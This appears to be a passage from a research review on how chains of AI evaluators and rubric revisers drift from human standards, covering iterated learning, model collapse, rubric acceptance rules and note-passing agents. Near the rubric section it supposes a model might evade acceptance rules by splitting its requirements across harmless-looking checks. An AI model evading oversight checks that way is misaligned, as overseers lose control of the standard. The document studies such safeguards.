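Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, used a model of iterated learning to ask when knowledge builds up over generations. They introduced posterior passing, in which each learner sees a little evidence from the world, updates its beliefs, and passes its whole posterior to the next learner as a prior. The chain then learns exactly as much as a single learner who saw all the evidence, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one likelihood after another, and the result is the same however many learners do the multiplying.

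In the grading example, the human standard, H, starts with a prior probability of 20% against the models' default, M. Suppose each evaluator sees one human label on a disputed report, people also err on 10% of these reports, and each evaluator passes its probability for H to the next. A label that favors H raises that probability from 20% to 69%, and a second raises it to 95%. Averaged over the labels people might give, the probability is 63% after one generation, 81% after two, 97% after five and 99.8% after ten.

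Evaluators usually pass on verdicts, which don't show how sure the evaluator was. According to Bryson (2010), in *Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression*, Beppu and Griffiths claimed that knowledge can accumulate only if learners communicate their beliefs about hypotheses. She agrees that this speeds up accumulation but denies that it is necessary. If it were, she argues, nobody could explain how people came to communicate such beliefs in the first place. She adds that the language simulations that inspired this work already showed accumulation without it.

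The world can also affect a chain without supplying any labels. Griffiths and Kalish's proof assumes that the things people talk about have no effect on which languages they find plausible. *Language Evolution Can Be Shaped by the Structure of the World* (Perfors and Navarro, 2014) drops this assumption and shows that the end point then depends on the structure of the world as well as on the prior. Its experiments with people supported the result. If evaluators behave similarly, a chain may come to favour standards that follow obvious groupings in the outputs, such as long and short reports, but this would keep the chain close to human criteria only if people care about the same groupings.

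### One human label per generation

Suppose each evaluator sees one label from its predecessor and one from people, and treats them as equally good evidence. A sampler whose predecessor held H adopts H with probability 0.808. If the predecessor held M, the probability is 0.250, up from 0.048 when both labels come from the predecessor. The long-run share of H is therefore 0.250 / (0.250 + 0.192), or 57%. The table compares this with other mixtures.

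| Labels from predecessor | Labels from people | Long-run share of H |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 1 | 55% |
| 0 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 2 | 85% |
| 0 | 2 | 81% |

A single human label in each generation nearly triples the share of H. The share would be even higher, at 63%, if evaluators saw the human label and ignored their predecessor.

The inherited label does harm because the successor gives it too much weight. The successor treats an inherited pass as nine times as likely if people hold H as if they hold M, which would be correct if the label came from people. But the label comes from an evaluator that holds H only 57% of the time. If people hold H, 55% of inherited labels are passes, and if people held M, 15% would be. An inherited pass is only 3.7 times as likely under H as under M. An inherited fail is about half as likely under H as under M, but the successor treats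 it as a ninth as likely.

A successor that used the correct ratios would adopt H 67% of the time, which is better than using the human label alone. So the inherited verdict contains some information about human criteria. But it also reflects the shared prior, and a successor that treats the verdict as independent evidence counts that prior twice, as the jurors with the notepad did with the trial evidence.

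With two human labels per generation, the predecessor is right much more often, so adding an inherited label helps even if the successor overrates it. A team can't tell from the chain's own verdicts whether the inherited label is helping, but it can compare a sample of those verdicts with human labels and give them less weight if the two often disagree.

With ten inherited labels and one human label per generation, a chain approaches nearly the same end point as with one of each, but far more slowly. The distance from the end point takes about 280 generations to halve. A chain that starts at H is therefore likely to stay there for a long time. A chain that has switched to M is also slow to return, even though people still supply a label in every generation.

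### When a limited message is worse than none

Posterior passing and single verdicts are two extremes. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, simulated what lies between them. Their learners estimated the chances of three outcomes, which were really 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner saw one outcome and passed its beliefs on through a channel that could carry only a certain number of bits. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.)

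After 20 generations, learners who passed on two or three bits did worse than learners who passed on none. Chains needed about six bits to beat someone who started with no expectations and learned alone. Performance improved sharply as capacity rose from there to about nine bits, then hardly changed. These figures depend on the task, but Prystawski and colleagues found the same general pattern with other settings.

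Low-capacity channels did harm because they passed on overconfident beliefs. At zero bits, every learner received a fairly firm but wrong belief that the three outcomes were equally likely, and one observation wasn't enough to overturn it. A brief message could similarly mislead a new evaluator if it stated "reports need advice" but left out how little evidence supported the claim.

The researchers also proved that a good channel isn't enough. The probability that a chain fails to identify the truth has a lower bound that depends both on how much information the learners pass on and on how much each new observation adds to what they already believe. For evaluators, this means that new human labels on uncontroversial reports help little. If the two standards disagree on one report in ten, a team that picks reports at random needs ten labels on average to get one on which the standards disagree.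 The team can do better by asking people to label reports on which several evaluators disagree, although this misses cases where all the evaluators make the same mistake.

### Keeping the original human data

Fresh labels are expensive, so teams may instead show every new evaluator the labels that people gave at the start. In the theory, this changes the prior. Each evaluator combines its original prior with the same human labels before it considers its predecessor's verdicts, so a chain of samplers settles at the posterior given the human labels alone. If people gave two labels, both passes, the chain settles at 95% for H instead of 20%.

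However, the chain can't improve on the kept labels. If one of the two labels was a pass and the other a fail, they cancel out and the chain still ends at 20%. The labels also don't cover kinds of output that didn't exist when people made them.

Research on model collapse supports keeping the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a chain in which each model fits a linear relationship to data and then generates data for the next. When new data replaced the old, the expected error grew in proportion to the number of generations. When each generation's data joined a growing pool that included the original, the expected error never exceeded π²/6, or about 1.64, times that of the first model. Random error from generation n enters a pool about n times as large as the first, so it adds only 1/n² as much to the squared error as the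 first generation's error does, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6. Experiments with models of text, molecules and images showed a similar contrast.

Later work has qualified this. Training on an ever larger pool takes more and more compute, and *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on a fixed-size sample from the pool still got worse, though gradually. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

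The limit of 1.64 applies to random errors, which partly cancel out, but evaluators may also share a bias that does not cancel out. Suppose every evaluator scores reports with advice 0.1 points higher than its training data justify. If each evaluator learns only from the last, the excess reaches 1 point after ten generations. If all the scores go into one pool, with equal amounts from people and from each evaluator, the excess is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 0.29 points. After 100 generations it is 0.52, and it continues to rise because the human scores make up an ever smaller part of the pool. Keeping the earlier data slows this drift, but the team would have to give the human scores a fixed share of the weight to stop it.

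### Rules for accepting changes to a rubric

When the chain consists of successive versions of a rubric, people can also control which changes take effect. The simplest way is to freeze the checks that people wrote. Asgari and colleagues compared freezing with other rules because free revision had badly damaged their rubrics for security reports. A small example, adapted from theirs, shows how the rules differ. A rubric has four checks, and an output passes only if it satisfies all of them.

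| Output | Correct verdict | Checks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fail | A |
| 2 | Fail | A, B |
| 3 | Fail | B, C, D |
| 4 | Pass | D |
| 5 | Pass | None |

Suppose people wrote all four checks, and a model proposes to delete A and add E, which requires advice on repairs. Only output 5 lacks such advice. Deleting A would wrongly let output 1 pass, and adding E would wrongly fail output 5.

The regression rule accepts or rejects a revision as a whole. It compares the old and new rubrics on labelled outputs, and accepts the new one if it passes at most one fewer correct output, catches at most one fewer flawed output, and still catches every unanticipated omission. The proposal passes one fewer correct output and catches one fewer flawed output, so the rule would accept it. Allowing one loss of each kind is too generous for five outputs, but more sensible for the 36 labelled reports in the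 experiment.

Under the provenance rule, a model can't delete or rewrite any check that came from people or human labels, so A would stay. The rule blocks a new check only if that check fails more than half of all outputs for that system. This requires no labels, but the rule would accept E, which fails just one output in five.

The Shapley rule uses the earlier method of dividing responsibility for each failure among the checks that caused it. A model can't delete a check that alone catches some flawed output, add one that contributes at all to failing a correct output, or rewrite one in a way that does either kind of damage. This rule would keep A and reject E. But it would let the model delete B, C and D in the same round, because output 3 fails all three and each looks redundant on its own, and output 3 would then pass. Asgari and colleagues advise recalculating the shares after every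 accepted change, although in their own tests they did so only between rounds.

The researchers applied the rules to ten of the chains from the security experiment. They used labels from four of the 12 systems for the regression rule, and all the results come from the other eight. For the Shapley rule, they hid each report's own label when choosing which checks to grade it with.

The regression rule rejected every revision in nine of the ten chains. In the tenth, a revision by Sonnet changed no verdict on the four systems used for testing, so the rule accepted it. On the other eight systems, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%. Asgari and colleagues also cite Ding and colleagues, who found that rubric edits that passed standard validation shifted a judge's preferences in other domains by up to 27.9%.

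The provenance rule fully protected the open-ended check that catches unanticipated omissions, but it let in some of Haiku's new requirements, which reduced the share of correct reports that passed to 83.3%. The Shapley rule kept out most harmful additions but often failed to protect the open-ended check. Each system had only one report with an unanticipated omission, so when the researchers hid its label, no evidence remained that the check was useful. The share of such omissions caught fell to between 25% and 50%. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw.

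Combining the Shapley rule with the freeze worked best, keeping nine of the ten chains within five percentage points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had reworded the open-ended check so heavily that the matching program treated it as a new check, and the rubric then contained both versions. The reworded version failed some correct reports, so the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% at the start to 58.3%.

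The freeze preserves a rubric's faults along with its strengths. Under the combined rule, the hand-written rubric still caught no unanticipated omissions. The rubric can also grow, because the rule keeps old checks and accepts new ones that look harmless. In the payroll example, it grew from six checks to 12. Small error rates add up in a long list. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, and their errors are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs would pass all ten.

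The rules were less reliable on data that people had labelled for other purposes. On RAGTruth, the combined rule kept the pass rate for faithful responses at its starting level. On SummEdits, it recovered only about half of what free revision had lost. Some of what came from the labels was in clauses of checks that partly matched the model's original wording, and the freeze covered only seven of the 11 checks.

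The researchers applied all these rules to revisions that models had already written, so no model had to revise a rubric that the rules had protected. The tests don't rule out that a model, after repeatedly getting the same refusal, might add its requirements in other ways, such as by spreading them over several checks that each look harmless.

### Building on notes or on the evidence

Acceptance rules limit the damage a reviser can do. Another approach is to give the reviser the evidence behind the current version. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested how much this matters for chains of AI agents that must work out the hidden rules of an unfamiliar game. Each of the 56 games had a short list of these rules. In one game, a player had to set two dials according to the brightness of some lamps and then press two buttons in the right order before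 time ran out.

In each chain, eight agents took turns playing the game once each. Each wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, who saw nothing else of the earlier games. For comparison, a single agent that remembered everything played eight times. A row of marks showed the player's progress from 0 to 5, so every agent received some evidence from the game itself as well as from its predecessor.

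The chains accumulated correct knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 with no information and 3.77 in the second half of a chain. But the single agent scored 4.41, and all six models learned less in a chain than alone. For four of them, the eighth agent in a chain did about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt.

Other versions of the chain showed where the knowledge was lost. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four attempts, on the ten games where its chains had lost the most.

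| What the player has from earlier attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the record of all attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record, with no note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of every attempt | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one had the full record. Most of the loss came from writing notes from earlier notes. Some rules become clear only when a player compares several attempts, and the agents left out observations they didn't yet understand. Asking for a more structured note made little difference, but allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83.

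These ten games exaggerate the benefit because they were chosen for their large losses. Over all 56 games, writing from the record raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16. GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70% of its loss on its ten worst games, while GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, recovered only 40% on its own ten worst. Access to the evidence therefore helps less if the writer can't interpret it.

When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but the next note corrected a wrong statement only 16% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but evaluators may fare worse because a batch of reports gives no signal when a standard is right. Liu recommends keeping the full record and rewriting each summary from it. For a rubric, that record would be the human labels and the outputs they refer to, and each new version should start from them instead of from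 the previous version's wording.

### When people's judgements change

All these anchors rely on human judgements made at a particular time, and people sometimes judge the same thing differently later. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, but they weren't told this.

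The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so this doesn't establish that standards had become more lenient. Individual ratings varied so much that chance alone would often produce an average change of this size. The researchers calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that her opinion had changed. Participants didn't significantly change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

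The study also shows how an unstable reference can mislead developers. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the participants' ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score of the repeated idea rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16. They conclude that the gain was temporary. However, the interval around −0.16 runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so the adjusted evaluator may have chosen ideas that were slightly better, slightly worse or about as good.

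Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some items in every round of human rating, which would let a team measure how much the ratings it uses as a reference change. One repeated item per person is too few to distinguish a changed standard from ordinary inconsistency, so a team would need several, preferably with several people rating each one. If the ratings shift consistently, the team still has to decide whether to follow them. Frozen checks would keep applying the old standard even after people had changed their minds for good reasons, but fresh labels would also bring in unintended changes. The team could show raters their old and new judgements together and ask which they stand by.
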